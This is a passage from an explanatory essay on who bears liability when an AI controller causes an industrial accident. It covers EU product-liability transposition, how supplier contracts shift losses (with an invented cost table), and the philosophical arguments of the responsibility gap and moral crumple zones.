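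Wolf Theiss lists Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland, Romania and Slovenia as still implementing the directive. The remaining 16 countries had not finished when Reed Smith counted in August, though some may have since. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive by the same date, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026). The rest of the UK keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

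These delays could affect claims, because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively to products sold from 9 December. Slovenia's would cover only products sold after the new law takes effect, so a controller sold there in the meantime might stay under the old rules permanently.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). It would have helped people who sue over somebody's fault, including the fault of a company that uses AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault caused the AI's output. Ruiz could have used such a presumption against her employer,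 which the Product Liability Directive mostly does not cover. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

### How contracts move the loss

Ruiz has no contract with the supplier, but the factory does, and that contract largely determines which company bears the cost in the end.

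Suppliers' terms can be very one-sided. TensorFlow, a popular free toolkit for building AI models, comes under the Apache License 2.0, which provides the software "as is" and makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using" it. A supplier that builds a controller with TensorFlow will therefore find it very hard to pass a claim on to the toolkit's developers. Commercial suppliers usually accept some liability but cap it, often at one year's fees. They may also ask the customer for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover claims that others bring against the supplier.

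Contracts for industrial AI controllers are rarely public, so the figures here are invented. The factory pays $150,000 a year, the supplier's liability is capped at that amount, and the factory has agreed to indemnify the supplier. A New York court orders the supplier to pay Ruiz $3 million, and the factory loses another $5 million in equipment and production:

| Loss | Who bears it, if the supplier is fully liable and the contract has no cap or indemnity | Who bears it under this contract |
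|---|---|---|
| Ruiz's compensation, $3 million | Supplier | Factory |
| Equipment and production, $5 million | Supplier | Factory $4.85 million, supplier $150,000 |
| Supplier's total | $8 million | $150,000 |

The indemnity is especially expensive for a New York employer. State law normally protects an employer from reimbursing a supplier that an injured employee has sued. The employer loses this protection if the injury is on a statutory list of "grave" injuries or if it agreed to an indemnity in writing before the accident. By signing the contract, the factory may have agreed to pay damages that Ruiz could not have won from it directly.

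Courts will not enforce every contract term that limits liability. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire-alarm company's dispatcher had ignored alarm signals, and New York's highest court held that a liability cap cannot protect a company from its own gross negligence. Installing an untested model in a running dryer without telling the factory might count as gross negligence. UK law forbids businesses to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their own negligence and requires other exclusions to be reasonable. Under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person, but companies can still agree among themselves who bears the loss.

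The directive makes one exception to protect small software firms. If a machine builder agrees by contract not to claim against a small supplier of defective software, that waiver is binding. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts left this clause out, and that Germany considered it unnecessary under its existing contract law.

Even a fair contract is of little use without evidence. Suppose the supplier had promised to cover all losses from "defects in the software". In the undocumented version, the factory can't prove that the software cut the airflow, and the directive's presumptions don't help because they apply only to claims by or for injured people. Reed Smith advises companies to make sure their contracts give them access to the information they may need to defend a claim. For an AI controller, that information includes its log.

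### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that AI creates a fault gap that the law cannot close. The best-known argument comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could know what was going to happen and had enough control to change it. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that keeps learning from experience, such as the lift controller in one of his examples, which learns from the movements of people in a building. He concludes that there will be harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible, and that society has to either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

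The documented explosion resembles this even though version 2.3 was a static model. Engineers tested it carefully, but it still did something nobody expected.

Industrial law assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong, and does not depend on anyone predicting a specific event, such as a fan movement. A drug company must have a quality unit before it starts production, a manufacturer is liable for defects however they arise, and workers' compensation pays regardless of who was to blame.

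Matthias also requires more foresight than process safety ever has. Plants have independent safety layers because nobody knows which controller will fail or when. Marsh could not have predicted that cold air and fine powder would cause this failure, but she could have foreseen that the model might cut the airflow too far, and asked for a cut-out with a wider safety margin. If a competent hazard analysis would have led her to do that, the documented version contains a fault after all, and the record will help investigators find it.

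This reply is convincing about compensation but less so about blame. Strict liability determines who pays Ruiz, but it does not establish that anyone wronged her, which may matter to her. If the hazard analysis was also sound, there is still a gap in who can be blamed. Such gaps also exist without AI, since a hidden flaw in a steel bolt can kill someone even when nobody was careless. AI could make them more common because a model can pass every reasonable test and still have failures that nobody thought to look for.

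Matthias's argument does not excuse the supplier and the factory when a decision is undocumented. The facts are missing because neither logged them, though both could have done so cheaply.

### When the signer takes the blame

The law can also assign too much responsibility to one person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the system takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

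One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so operators believed it was shut. Much of the early blame fell on them, although they were acting on misleading information.

There appears to be no published judgment yet on an accident in which an AI model controlled industrial equipment. The closest criminal case involves a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. US accident investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also found that Uber had assessed risks and supervised its drivers inadequately. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and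 received three years' probation. The case only partly supports Elish's claim. Uber escaped criminal liability for failings that made Vasquez's inattention more dangerous, but Vasquez could have watched the road.

Drug and safety law protects the signer better than this case might suggest. The defendant convicted in Park was a company president, and the defence of powerlessness is for people who could not have acted. Section 37 is aimed at senior officers. But an employer can dismiss a reviewer without a conviction, and her name on a bad deviation report is much easier to find than the manager who gave her 60 reports to check in a day. In experiments, even attentive reviewers missed up to half of a model's errors, so a signature alone is weak evidence that the signer was careless.

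A company can test a sign-off by asking what would have happened if the signer had refused. Marsh could have kept the old version running while engineers did more tests, so it is fair to ask her why she approved the new one. If refusing would have stopped production and the site director would have overruled her within the hour, the director made the decision and should sign for it. The approval form should also list the evidence the signer saw and any concerns they raised.

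Ruiz, who was injured in the accident, is even more exposed than Marsh. She was the operator on duty, but she had no realistic chance of noticing a change that the model made between two glances at the screen. Without the log she is one of three suspects, while in the documented version the log is enough to clear her within minutes.
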